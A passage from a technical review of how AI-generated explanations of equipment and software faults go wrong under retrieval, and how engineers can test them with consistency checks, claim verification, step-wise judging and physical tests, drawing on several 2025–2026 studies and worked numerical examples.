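Pöttgen and colleagues tested this by asking their Mattermost system ten questions on other subjects, half of them about neighbouring topics such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. They instructed the models to rely only on the retrieved text and to say when information was missing. Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored only 0.20 out of 1 for support but 0.63 for agreement with the reference answers, so it was largely answering from memory. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.97 for support and 0.00 for agreement, as expected of a model that declines to answer.

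Pöttgen and colleagues set the ranking step to return 15 chunks, and the retrieved chunks scored close to zero for relevance. They take the low scores to mean that the search correctly withheld material. More likely, the models received 15 irrelevant chunks, and only some of the models recognized them as irrelevant.

A wrong label can also make the search return the wrong documents. If the blade detector mistakes coating damage for dirt, the search will probably return a cleaning procedure. The model that writes the report never receives the photograph, so it can't check the label against the image. Its report will recommend cleaning and cite a genuine procedure that seems to confirm the wrong label.

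Adding the photograph to the prompt may not solve this. According to *Global Logic and Local Search*, multimodal models that receive worked examples often favour the text and neglect fine visual detail when text and image conflict. The chipped bottle was an extreme case, in which one false sentence in the prompt made a model reject a defect it had recognized. The paper's system therefore has the model list visible facts about the product before comparing them with the standards. An engineer can do the same by having the model describe the photograph before giving it the retrieved page.

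Even when the search finds the right passage, the model may not use it. *RECTIFY* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) presents a tool that sorts the failures of retrieval systems into 23 types and suggests a repair for each. In a test of three kinds of search on 100 synthetic questions, keyword search left 16 answers in need of repair, seven because the passages contained too much irrelevant material. Search by meaning left five, none for that reason, and combining the two left six. In five of those six, the model had received relevant evidence but underused it. A better search can't repair such answers, so the tool suggests changing the prompt. The counts are small, and the same model, Mistral-7B, wrote and graded the answers.

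A model can also claim more than a passage establishes. Two types of error on Murugaraj and colleagues' list are especially relevant to faults: inferring a causal link that isn't in the text, and dropping a qualifier. Suppose a manual contains the sentence "An overtightened clamp may mark the sheath", and the model writes "An overtightened clamp cut the sheath." The model has dropped "may", turned a mark into a cut, and applied a general warning to a particular cable. A technician who checks the citation will find a sentence about clamps and sheaths, and may take it as confirmation.

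The documents may also contradict each other. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, took five accurate documents and added five copies with false values, such as a speed of light of 250,000 kilometres per second. The average similarity between the questions and the retrieved passages was 0.884 with the false copies and 0.871 without them. Similarity couldn't reveal the contradictions because a false passage about the speed of light is as relevant to the question as a true one. In a plant, an old edition of a manual with an outdated torque setting could score as highly as the current one.

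González and Díaz look for such conflicts before anyone asks a question. A model extracts facts from every document as an entity, an attribute and a value, and a program flags any attribute whose value differs between documents. The extraction recovered 34 of 40 selected facts, so it would miss some conflicts. The program could also raise false alarms in a plant where two versions of a machine have different settings.

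### A hundred faults, with documents

A high support score can hide these failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant tests its system on 100 faults with known causes. The search fetches the right document for 70 of them. The model's explanations are correct for 80 percent of those 70 faults and for 10 percent of the other 30:

$$70\times 0.80+30\times 0.10=56+3=59$$

A model judge then compares each explanation with the documents in the prompt and finds that the documents support 95 of the 100. But 59 explanations are correct, so at least 95 − 59 = 36 are wrong even though the documents support them. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the retrieved documents support 95 percent of the explanations, even though 41 percent of all 100 are wrong.

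A developer can also use these figures to decide what to improve. A perfect search would raise the number of correct explanations to 80. If the search stayed the same but the AI always used the right documents correctly when it received them, the number would rise only to 73.

To find out whether retrieval helps, the plant also needs to test the model without documents. Suppose it explains half the faults in each group correctly. For the 70 faults with the right document, retrieval raises the number of correct explanations from 35 to 56. For the other 30, it lowers the number from 15 to 3. The net gain is nine correct explanations, but 12 faults the model would have explained correctly by itself now have a wrong explanation that a document seems to support.

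### Two experiments that varied the evidence

In *X-LocVul*, Le and Huynh (2026) tested how much an explanation improves when its evidence improves. They studied security weaknesses in C and C++ programs, using a chain of three models. One flags a function as vulnerable and predicts the type of weakness, another predicts the faulty line, and the last writes the explanation.

The model that predicts the line generates code, and in 90.8 percent of cases its output didn't exactly match any line in the function. A program therefore replaced the output with the most similar real line, which matched the ground truth 83.8 percent of the time. This replacement makes even wrong predictions look credible, because they point to code that exists.

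Le and Huynh had the last model write four explanations for each of 50 vulnerable functions, giving it different evidence each time. Two people rated the explanations without being told which evidence the model had received, though they could often guess. The first four columns of numbers are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Evidence in the prompt | Root cause | Support from evidence | Match with true weakness type | Usefulness for repair | Share with an unsupported claim |
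|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The function only | 1.40 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| Plus the predicted line | 1.34 | 3.42 | 1.72 | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| Plus the predicted line and weakness type | 1.40 | 3.51 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 0.86 |
| Plus the true line and weakness type | 1.86 | 4.43 | 3.70 | 1.59 | 0.87 |

Adding the predicted line made the explanations much better supported but didn't improve their account of the root cause. Adding the predicted weakness type didn't help either. This is unsurprising, because the model that predicted it did very poorly in a separate test, where its best F1 score averaged over the weakness types was 0.101.

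When the prompt included the true line and weakness type, support rose again, and the explanations were much more likely to match the true type. Some of those matches may have been copied from the prompt. The root-cause rating rose only to 1.86, and the rise was not statistically significant after correcting for 15 comparisons. Of the explanations, 87 percent still contained an unsupported claim.

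The explainer was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which may be too small to explain a vulnerability. The sample also left out functions for which any part of the chain produced no output, so results in normal use could be worse.

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with phone and survey data from college students. They selected days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was well below that student's usual level, and asked three models to explain why. They gave the models one of three amounts of evidence. The smallest covered only activity, sleep and mood. The next added signals such as phone use and conversation, and the largest also included context such as location, classes or deadlines.

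Each model also received two prompts. The open prompt asked what might have caused the change. The bounded prompt also told the model to stay within the listed evidence, mention missing data, separate observation from inference and express uncertainty. The models produced 14,922 explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it named a cause that the evidence did not support. The overreach score is the share of "yes" answers.

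With the open prompt, the average score was between 0.139 and 0.168 across the three datasets, or two to three kinds of overreach per explanation. The models usually described the change and the order of events correctly, then added a cause, such as stress or fatigue, that the data did not establish. The table shows how the open-prompt scores changed between the smallest and the largest amount of evidence, and how much the bounded prompt lowered each model's scores overall.

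| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience | Reduction from the bounded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.123 to 0.123 | 0.123 to 0.016 | 0.131 to 0.016 | 23 to 46% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.175 to 0.159 | 0.177 to 0.144 | 0.169 to 0.090 | 6 to 18% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.211 to 0.223 | 0.193 to 0.215 | 0.194 to 0.200 | 59 to 63% |

More evidence greatly reduced overreach for Llama in two datasets but slightly increased it for GPT-5-nano in all three. Zhu and colleagues argue that the risk is highest when the data are rich enough to suggest a cause but not to establish it. For instance, a deadline in the calendar makes stress a natural explanation for a bad night. In a plant, a shift schedule could make operator fatigue a natural explanation for a fault.

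The bounded prompt helped GPT-5-nano most, but the model still scored about 0.08. Zhu and colleagues point out that cautious wording doesn't solve the problem, because "This may suggest stress" is still unsupported if the data contain no sign of stress.

This experiment measured support but couldn't measure correctness, because nobody had recorded why the students slept badly. Attributing a student's poor sleep to stress would count as overreach even if the student was stressed. The score for a single explanation is also less reliable than an average over thousands. When two researchers scored 100 explanations, their scores differed by 0.091 on average, which is more than the bounded prompt's average effect in any dataset.

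These models are all small, and leading models may use evidence much better. In the cloud diagnosis tests, wrong answers despite complete evidence were far less common with GPT-5 than with the smaller Qwen3-14B. But an agent using GPT-5.5 often found useful evidence about telecom faults and still blamed the wrong mechanism or device. Those tests scored the diagnosis, so they don't show how often a strong model's written explanation goes beyond its evidence.

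### Where retrieval helped

Retrieval can improve inspection when it supplies basic facts about the product. In *Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning*, adding only the retrieved descriptions raised Qwen3-VL-8B's detection accuracy on all four of MMAD's image collections, by an average of 3.2 points.

The relevance of the descriptions mattered. In a comparison on MVTec AD and VisA, the system averaged 82.0 percent without descriptions, 84.9 percent with the two best matches and 81.1 percent with two chosen at random. The random descriptions lowered the average slightly, even though text about a different product should be fairly easy to ignore. A page about the right product but the wrong defect could do more harm.

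The complete system, which also refines the model's internal reasoning, helped more with identifying the type of defect than with locating it. For Qwen3-VL-8B with a normal reference image, accuracy rose from 62.3 to 75.1 percent on type but only from 60.3 to 62.8 percent on location. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose from 55.2 to 68.0 percent on type but fell from 69.0 to 60.8 percent on location. A description of typical defects can help a model name a defect, but it contains no information about where the defect is on a particular item. These are multiple-choice scores, so they don't show whether the models' free-text explanations improved.

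The results from Bosch come closer to everyday maintenance. In a trial of the system in *SuSi-RAG*, retrieval accuracy rose from 61.5 to 96.2 percent, and expert ratings of answer quality rose from 44.9 to 84.1 percent. The system then ran on a production line for eight months and handled more than 10,000 interactions, with a confirmed error rate of 3.75 percent. The researchers rightly describe the remaining 96.25 percent as an upper bound on accuracy, because unconfirmed errors would count as correct answers. They also say the trial needs more expert-checked queries.

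Pöttgen and colleagues asked ten questions about how Mattermost behaves and scored the answers in two ways. One score measured whether the retrieved issues supported the answer. The other measured agreement with Mattermost's official documentation, which the system could not search. This second score tests correctness, provided the documentation is up to date. Phi-4 scored 1.00 for support and 0.82 for agreement, and Qwen 2.5 scored 1.00 and 0.90, so even full support did not guarantee that an answer matched the documentation.

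These are good scores for small models, but they don't show how much retrieval contributed, because Pöttgen and colleagues did not ask the same ten questions without it. Mattermost is a public project, so the models may have learned about it in training. The judge, Granite 3.1, was one of the five models under test, and its scoring was sometimes lenient. When the researchers compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with reference answers to other questions, they still scored 0.23 for agreement.

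*REPORT-OPS* (Konate, Akewar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of which parts of a retrieval system help. The system it describes writes reports about the supercomputers at a US national laboratory. A typical question is why use of one machine fell in a particular month. Demand may have dropped, but a long queue of jobs ready to run would contradict that. An outage could be the cause, but only if it affected the same machine in the same month.

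The researchers wrote rules that specify which records each kind of claim requires and which source, machine and period the records must come from. A final "evidence gate" checks the records and determines whether the system answers, adds a qualification or withholds the claim. The researchers tested five versions of the system on 68 questions, using three language models to write the reports. Two model judges graded the reports against an answer key, and a report passed if its average score was at least 80 out of 100.

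| Version | Reports that passed | Claims with valid support | Unqualified answers when caution was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 4.4% | 24.9% | 76.0% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 6.4% | 23.6% | 97.4% |
| Ordinary retrieval with a check afterwards | 7.0% | 25.6% | 89.8% |
| Source rules and structured records | 70.4% | 40.6% | 82.1% |
| The same with the evidence gate | 68.6% | 90.1% | 76.9% |

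Ordinary retrieval barely raised the pass rate, and it made the models less cautious. When the evidence was too weak for a plain answer, they gave one anyway 97.4 percent of the time, compared with 76.0 percent without retrieval. Only 13 of the 68 questions had evidence this weak, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase fits the idea that documents in the prompt make a model more likely to answer.

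Most of the improvement in the pass rate came from the source rules and structured records. The evidence gate then more than doubled the share of claims with valid support but didn't raise the pass rate. It did so partly by removing unsupported claims, which makes a report safer to rely on but doesn't supply a missing diagnosis.

Konate and colleagues gave every version the same evidence for the thirteen questions that asked for an explanation. With raw records, 30.5 percent of the explanations were accurate. Sorting the records into types raised this to 34.0 percent. Adding rules about how conditions relate, such as that a long queue contradicts low demand, raised it to 51.4 percent. Checking the claims raised it to 55.5 percent, though that last gain was not statistically significant.

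They also changed one piece of evidence at a time, for example by moving an outage outside the period in question, to see whether the models' explanations changed accordingly. Even with well-organized evidence, the explanations changed as they should have in at most 41.2 percent of these tests.

The same researchers wrote the rules, the questions and the answer key, using records from one computing centre. Their results are therefore good evidence that expert knowledge about known causes helps a model explain them, but they provide little evidence about causes missing from the rules. A plant would have to write its own rules, which is a lot of work, but it could start with its few most common or most expensive faults.

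The system's handling of searches that return nothing is worth copying. It marks the evidence as missing if the maintenance log is accessible but has no matching entry, and as unavailable if the log is offline or the search times out. It does not conclude in either case that no maintenance took place. A simpler system might pass the model an empty result in both cases, and the model could then write that the machine had received no maintenance.

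### The comparison to run

To measure what retrieval changes in a particular plant, an evaluator can have the same model explain the same known faults under four conditions that differ only in the documents supplied. The photograph, the settings and the rest of the prompt stay the same. The figures below come from the invented example of the plant with 100 faults.

| Documents in the prompt | Correct explanations | What the result measures |
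|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | What the model can do with the photograph and its general knowledge |
| Whatever the search retrieves | 59 | The system as the plant would use it |
| The right document, chosen by a person | 80 | How well the model uses good evidence |
| A plausible document about the wrong fault | 10 | How easily bad evidence misleads the model |

Here, search errors reduce the number of correct explanations by 21, from 80 to 59. Another 20 explanations are wrong even with the right document, because the model misuses it or because the document isn't enough to answer the question. The model does much worse with a wrong document than with no document, so the plant would benefit from a search that returns nothing when it has no good match.

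The deliberately wrong document should be one the search could realistically return. For the cable with a cut, this could be the manual's page on scratches, in the same format and about as long as the right page. A page about a pump would be too easy to dismiss, so the test would overstate the model's resistance to wrong evidence.

The right document must not give away the answer. If the index contains records of past repairs, the evaluator has to remove the one for the fault under test and any later report that mentions it. Otherwise the model can copy a diagnosis that would not exist yet when a real alarm goes off.

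Each explanation needs separate scores for correctness and support, and the type, location, cause and remedy should each have their own correctness score, because a manual may improve the remedy but not the location. When the wrong document is supplied, a high support score is a bad sign, because it means the explanation is based on the document instead of the photograph. The evaluator can also count how many explanations include a warning that the document doesn't seem to fit.

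Finally, the evaluator should count how many explanations change from wrong to right with retrieval and how many change from right to wrong, because the totals don't show this. If *b* explanations become right and *c* become wrong, and retrieval has no real effect, the net change has a standard error of about √(*b* + *c*). In the invented plant, suppose 21 explanations become right and 12 become wrong. The net gain is 9 and the standard error is √33, or about 5.7, so the gain could easily be due to chance. With 400 faults and the same proportions, the net gain would be 36 and the standard error about 11.5, which would be good evidence that retrieval helps.

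## Checking an explanation before the true cause is known

When an alarm goes off on a working production line, nobody knows the true fault yet or can score the explanation for correctness. Engineers can still run four kinds of check, but each misses some errors.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again under changed conditions | Explanations that the model contradicts | An error that the model repeats every time |
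| Compare each claim with the supplied evidence | Claims that the evidence doesn't support | Claims that follow from the wrong document or a false reading |
| Score each step of the visual reasoning | Steps that don't fit the picture or the earlier steps | Errors that all the judges share |
| Test the equipment | A false cause that predicts a different result | A rival cause that predicts the same result |

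### Asking again under changed conditions

SelfCheckGPT automates the simplest consistency check, asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a more demanding check called MetaReJ, which tests systems that repair software bugs and explain their repairs. MetaReJ changes the buggy program instead of repeating the question.

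One example is JacksonCore-8, a bug in a Java function that returns stored text. When the text is in a single segment, the function returns that segment without checking that it exists. A repair system called ReInFix explained this correctly and added the missing check. Another, ThinkRepair, wrongly said that the mistake was returning the segment, and its repair was incorrect even though it passed every available test.

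MetaReJ checks such explanations in four steps:

1. It makes variants of the buggy program. Some keep the bug, for instance by rearranging the same conditions into nested blocks. Others change what the program does, for instance by replacing "at least zero" with "more than zero" in one condition. MetaReJ then runs the available tests. A variant with the same bug has to fail the same tests as the original, and a variant with a different bug has to fail different ones.
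2. It shows the repair system its original repair and asks how to fix each variant.
3. It asks the same system whether each new explanation also applies to the original program. The answer should be "yes" if the variant has the same bug and "no" if it has a different one.
4. It calculates the share of unexpected answers, counting "not sure" as half. By default it uses five variants of each kind:

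$$\text{violation score}=\frac{\text{unexpected answers}+0.5\times\text{"not sure" answers}}{10}$$

MetaReJ flags the original explanation as wrong if the score is above 0.5. On JacksonCore-8, ThinkRepair rejected its own explanation of that bug and accepted the one for a different bug. ThinkRepair scored 1, and ReInFix scored 0.

To measure how well this works, two annotators independently labelled 1,756 explanations from three repair systems, using the developers' fixes as a guide. A third annotator joined the discussion when they disagreed or were unsure. They found 1,217 (69.3 percent) incorrect. The systems used GPT-4o and CodeLlama 13B, so newer systems may well do better.

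In the table, precision is the share of flagged explanations that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong explanations that the method flagged.

| Repair system | Explanations that were wrong | MetaReJ precision | MetaReJ recall | SelfCheckGPT precision | SelfCheckGPT recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 87.5% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| ReInFix | 57.1% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
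| MORepair | 70.7% | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Overall share, average scores | 69.3% | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.19 |

SelfCheckGPT's main weakness is recall, since it missed about four in five wrong explanations. Its precision is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every ThinkRepair explanation would already give a precision of 0.875.

Suppose an engineer runs MetaReJ on 1,000 explanations, of which 693 are wrong. At its average recall and precision, it flags about 482 explanations, of which 444 are wrong and 38 are correct. Of the 518 it doesn't flag, about 249, or 48 percent, are also wrong. These figures are approximate because they apply averages from three different systems to one group of explanations, but calculating them separately for each system gives almost the same result, about 49 percent. For SelfCheckGPT, the same calculation gives 66 percent, hardly better than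 the original 69 percent.

A flag from MetaReJ is therefore informative, but the absence of a flag isn't enough reason to trust an explanation. MetaReJ's precision would also fall with a better repair system. If only 200 of the 1,000 explanations were wrong, and MetaReJ still caught 64 percent of them and passed 80 percent of the correct ones (its average in the study), it would flag 128 wrong explanations and 160 correct ones.

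Many of the misses occur when the system gives the same wrong explanation each time. In the bug Lang-12, a function that generates random text failed to check whether its list of allowed characters was missing or empty. ThinkRepair blamed a different condition but still passed both checks. When given a variant with the same bug, it repeated the false explanation and judged that it also applied to the original program. It wrote a new explanation for a variant with a different bug, and correctly judged that this one did not apply to the original.

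*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied such repeated errors with trivia and science questions. It counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A detector that measured how much the answers varied had an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The poor result for self-consistent errors follows almost from the definition, because the detector relies on variation and these answers don't vary in meaning. Repeating a question can also cast doubt on a correct answer. *SAC3* (2023) describes a case where ChatGPT's first answer was right but several further samples were wrong.

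A different model may catch errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to some questions, and that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of them. But when Nguyen Tung and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 answer the "does this apply?" questions, average recall rose from 0.64 to 0.67 and precision fell from 0.92 to 0.84. It is probably better to have the second model explain the fault from the original evidence, without seeing the first explanation, and then compare the two explanations.

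An engineer can easily test an explanation of a photograph by flipping the image left to right. If the model placed a cut at the lower left, it should now place it at the lower right. Small changes in brightness should not change the fault it names. These tests can reveal that the model guessed the fault's type or location, but they provide little evidence about its cause.

### Checking each claim against the evidence

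Once each claim in an explanation has been checked against the evidence, a system can delete or rewrite the unsupported ones. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared ways of doing this on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. The answers were summaries, replies to questions and descriptions written from data, and none concerned equipment faults.

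The answers contained 7,926 claims. For each one, Qwen-2.5-32B judged whether the source supported it, and the researchers turned the probabilities of its two possible replies into a score:

$$\text{support}=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 were eligible for repair. The researchers tried three methods. The first deleted every eligible claim. The second replaced the claim with the most similar passage from the source, or deleted it if the replacement failed a check. The third had a smaller model rewrite the claim, and fell back on the other two methods if the rewrite failed. Before accepting new text, the program checked it for numbers, dates and names missing from the source and recalculated the support score.

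| Method | Claims kept | Text kept | Answers that still had unsupported content, according to Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | About 75% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 80.1% | 70.5% |

Deletion removed more unsupported content than the other methods, but it also removed some true content. In one answer, a claim combined an arrest date that wasn't in the source with a possible prison sentence that was. Deletion removed both details, while rewriting removed only the date. Replacement could go badly wrong, as when the program replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a remark about its confusing menu. Under the study's measures, that remark counts as kept text, so a high figure for text kept doesn't mean the remaining text is useful.

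The larger problem was false alarms. The verifier caught 85.8 percent of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported, but the annotators had marked only 40.1 percent of the claims it flagged. As a result, the system edited 83.5 percent of the answers that the annotators had found free of unsupported content. The model judges were also too strict, and Llama-3.1-70B recognized only 21.6 percent of those answers as clean. All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, which is better evidence than the percentages in the last column.

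Deleting an unsupported cause from a fault explanation seems safer than rewriting it, because a rewrite can introduce a new error. The display should then show the cause as unknown. Otherwise the reader can't tell that the system removed anything.

A claim can pass this check and still be false, because the evidence may concern a different fault. A strict check can also block correct diagnoses, because a model may name the right cause without gathering all the evidence needed to confirm it. Wang and colleagues designed Cloud-OpsBench to assess whether the evidence is complete as well as whether the answer is correct.

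Ordinary code can check some causal claims. The instructions that Riddell and colleagues wrote for labelling errors in software diagnoses include checking timestamps to see whether the stated cause came after its effect, checking that the path from cause to effect uses connections that exist, and checking that any claim about one of several identical components has evidence specific to that component. Passing these checks shows only that a cause is possible. A plant could apply the same rules to its pumps and valves, as long as their clocks agree and the rules allow for faults that begin before a sensor first records them.

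### Checking the visual reasoning step by step

Some errors enter partway through an explanation. A model may find a mark in the right place, wrongly decide that its edges are rough, and then reason correctly from that detail to abrasion. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop such errors before the model builds on them.

At each step, the model generates three candidates for the next sentence. Three judges, all copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different instructions, each score every candidate from 0 to 1 without access to the others' scores. One checks the sentence against the image, another checks whether it follows from the earlier steps, and the third checks whether it is relevant to the question.

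A formula then moves each judge's score toward the others'. If *r*ᵢ is the original score of judge *i*, *s*ᵢ is the adjusted score and *m*ᵢ is the average of the other two adjusted scores, then

$$s_i=\frac{m_i+\lambda_i r_i}{1+\lambda_i}$$

A larger λ keeps a judge's score closer to its original value. The visual judge has a λ of 1.5, the logical judge 1.0 and the relevance judge 0.8. A sentence passes if the adjusted scores average more than 0.6 and their average distance from that mean is less than 0.1.

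Suppose a sentence's original scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The adjusted scores are about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. Their average of 0.71 is high enough, but they differ from it by 0.11 on average, which is too much, so the sentence fails. A sentence with three original scores of 0.7 passes, although its original average is the same. If several sentences pass, the system picks the one with the highest adjusted average.

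Across six sets of general visual questions, average accuracy rose from 66.3 to 70.2 percent. Choosing the sentence with the highest average score gave 68.7 percent, so the disagreement formula accounted for less than half of the gain. The whole process took 3.8 times as long as the model alone. These figures measure final answers, and Sinha and colleagues did not test explanations of industrial faults.

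The process can also remove a correct observation. In one example, a model was asked how many windows had blinds. Without VERDICT, it identified a white blind partly covering the left window and answered correctly. With VERDICT, it checked again, rejected the partly visible blind and answered zero. The same process could remove a faint scratch or a defect at the edge of a photograph from an explanation.

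In another example, the model had to compare the heights of a notebook and a step stool that wasn't visible. Without VERDICT, it used general knowledge about step stools and answered correctly. With VERDICT, it treated the missing stool as having no position and answered incorrectly. Fault explanations often depend on similar inferences, especially about causes. Labeling such an inference as unconfirmed makes more sense than deleting it because it concerns something that can't be seen.

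Of the rejected steps, 48.1 percent on one set of spatial questions and 72.9 percent on another came from reasoning that ended in the right answer. Disagreement between the judges is therefore a weak sign that an answer is wrong. Agreement can also mislead, because all three judges may be confidently wrong, and copies of one model may well share the same visual weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues did not measure how often the judges agree on a wrong verdict.

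When no sentence passes, VERDICT still picks the best of the three and continues. This happened on about 15 percent of steps, and the questions were harder than average. An inspection system could instead stop and send the case to a person for review.

### Testing the equipment

A physical test can provide evidence that wasn't available when the model wrote its explanation. The test is useful only if its result would probably be different if the stated cause were false. For example, if most cartons are worn, finding a worn one does little to show that packing damaged a cable.

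The table shows possible tests for the cable with damaged insulation.

| Claim | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The mark is only a surface scratch | Measure electrical leakage through the insulation at the mark | Current leaks through |
| The damage is at the upper right | Examine that area under magnification | The insulation there is intact |
| Packing caused the damage | Inspect cables from the same line just before packing | They already have the same damage |
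| A worn blade caused the damage | Fit a new blade and run another batch | The damage continues at the same rate |

A language model can help by proposing these tests. Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, describe a system that looks for an observation that would weaken its current diagnosis. In their example, a water pump sometimes fails to start, and the possible causes include a faulty pressure switch, a weak starting capacitor and a mechanical obstruction. If the pump delivers water normally once it is running, a permanent obstruction becomes less likely. If the motor hums during a failed start, it is probably receiving power, which counts against the switch.

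The system gives each cause a weight *w*, multiplies it by a factor φ for how well the new answer fits, and rescales the weights to add up to 1:

$$w_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{w_i\,\varphi_i}{\sum_j w_j\,\varphi_j}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the switch starts with a weight of 0.5, the capacitor 0.3 and a jammed motor 0.2. If a hum multiplies the switch's weight by 0.5 and the other two by 1.5, the new weights are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. The capacitor now has the highest weight, but a jammed motor could also hum. If the user doesn't know whether the motor hums, the weights keep their starting values. Marozzo and Liò stress that these weights are not calibrated probabilities.

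The system asks only about things the user may already have noticed and doesn't request new tests. A technician could go further by fitting a capacitor known to work. If the pump still fails, the old capacitor was not the only cause. If the pump starts, the technician should put the old capacitor back and see whether the fault returns, because swapping the parts may have fixed a loose connection.

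An intermittent fault needs repeated tests. If the pump normally fails one start in five and each start is independent, it has an 11 percent chance of starting ten times in a row without any repair (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). It takes 14 successful starts to bring that chance below 5 percent.

*Tracing the Cascade* (2026) applies a similar rule to errors made by AI agents. It accepts a false claim as the root cause of a wrong outcome only if correcting the claim and running the agent again produces the right outcome. Engineers can do the same with software or a simulation, where they can change one thing and repeat the run. On real equipment, they also have to make sure the test is safe and won't destroy evidence.

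Ranking possible causes gives engineers an order in which to test them. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, ranked possible causes of software faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Several AI agents analysed each incident separately, using different methods. Only one agent saw the cause suggested by the person who reported the fault, so that a mistaken suggestion could not influence the others. Causes ranked higher if several agents found them independently.

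The researchers compared the AI's explanations of 12 past incidents with the known fixes. In 10 incidents, at least one of the three highest-ranked causes pointed to the right file. One expert accepted at least one of those three explanations in nine incidents, but another did so in only four. Finding the right file therefore did not establish why the truck had failed, and even experts who knew the fix disagreed about which explanations were acceptable.

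### When to show only the alarm

A failed check is a reason to withhold the explanation, but not the alarm. If the model's explanations conflict on whether a cable is cut or scratched, the cable may still be unsafe. The operator should still get the alarm, the photograph or readings, and any location the detector marked.

The system can often withhold one claim and show the rest. Nobody has tested the following rules as a set, but they are a reasonable starting point.

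| Situation | What to show |
|---|---|
| The image is missing or unreadable | The alarm and a notice about the image |
| The named fault or location changes when it shouldn't | The alarm and the original evidence |
| The type and location are stable, but nothing establishes the cause | The type and location, "cause unknown", and a test that could identify it |
| The search finds no procedure for this fault | The description without a remedy |
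| Acting on a wrong explanation could injure someone or cause irreversible damage | No cause or remedy until a qualified person has confirmed them |

If the type is uncertain, the system should also withhold any remedy that depends on it. An explanation that passes every automatic check still needs the label "unconfirmed". The plant should test any quality score before showing it to readers.

For less dangerous faults, the plant can compare costs. Let *p* be the probability that an explanation is wrong, *C*_w the cost of acting on a wrong one, and *C*_h the cost of holding back a correct one. Showing the explanation is worthwhile if

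$$p\,C_w<(1-p)\,C_h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{C_h}{C_h+C_w}$$

If a wrong repair costs $900 and the extra diagnosis after withholding a correct explanation costs $100, the plant should show explanations only when fewer than 10 percent are wrong. About 48 percent of the explanations that MetaReJ left unflagged were wrong, which is far above that threshold. The threshold assumes that readers act on whatever they see, so it can be higher if they always test the cause first.

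A system that withholds a cause can still help the engineer. Seegers and colleagues' system also produced a timeline of events from each truck's recording. Both experts said the timeline narrowed the search to at least the right area in eight of the 12 incidents, including two where neither expert accepted any of the proposed causes.

### Using confirmed repairs as new test cases

The plant can estimate *p* only from cases where someone later establishes the true cause. Before the repair begins, it should save the original evidence, the exact explanation and the results of the automatic checks. If possible, the technician should record the fault's type and location before reading the explanation, so the model's wording doesn't influence the record.

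The repair record needs to include the test that identified the cause, the part or setting the technician changed, and whether the fault returned. If the technician replaced three parts at once, the cause should remain "unknown". If the model's explanation were entered instead, the model would be checked against its own guess and would appear to have been right.

The plant should also investigate a random sample of explanations that passed the checks. In the worked example with 1,000 explanations, following up only the 482 flagged ones would show that MetaReJ's flags were usually right, but would not reveal the 249 errors it missed. A random sample of 100 unflagged explanations would contain about 48 wrong ones. The test set should also include false alarms and cases where the system withheld its explanation, since the withheld explanations show how often it held back a correct one.

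New repair records are also useful for retrieval and training, but a case used for either is no longer a fair test. One solution is to split cases by date, using older repairs for retrieval and training and the newest for testing. Related faults need to stay on the same side of the split. If one worn blade cut 50 cables, putting 49 of them in the search index and the last in the test set would mostly test whether the model could copy an earlier diagnosis.
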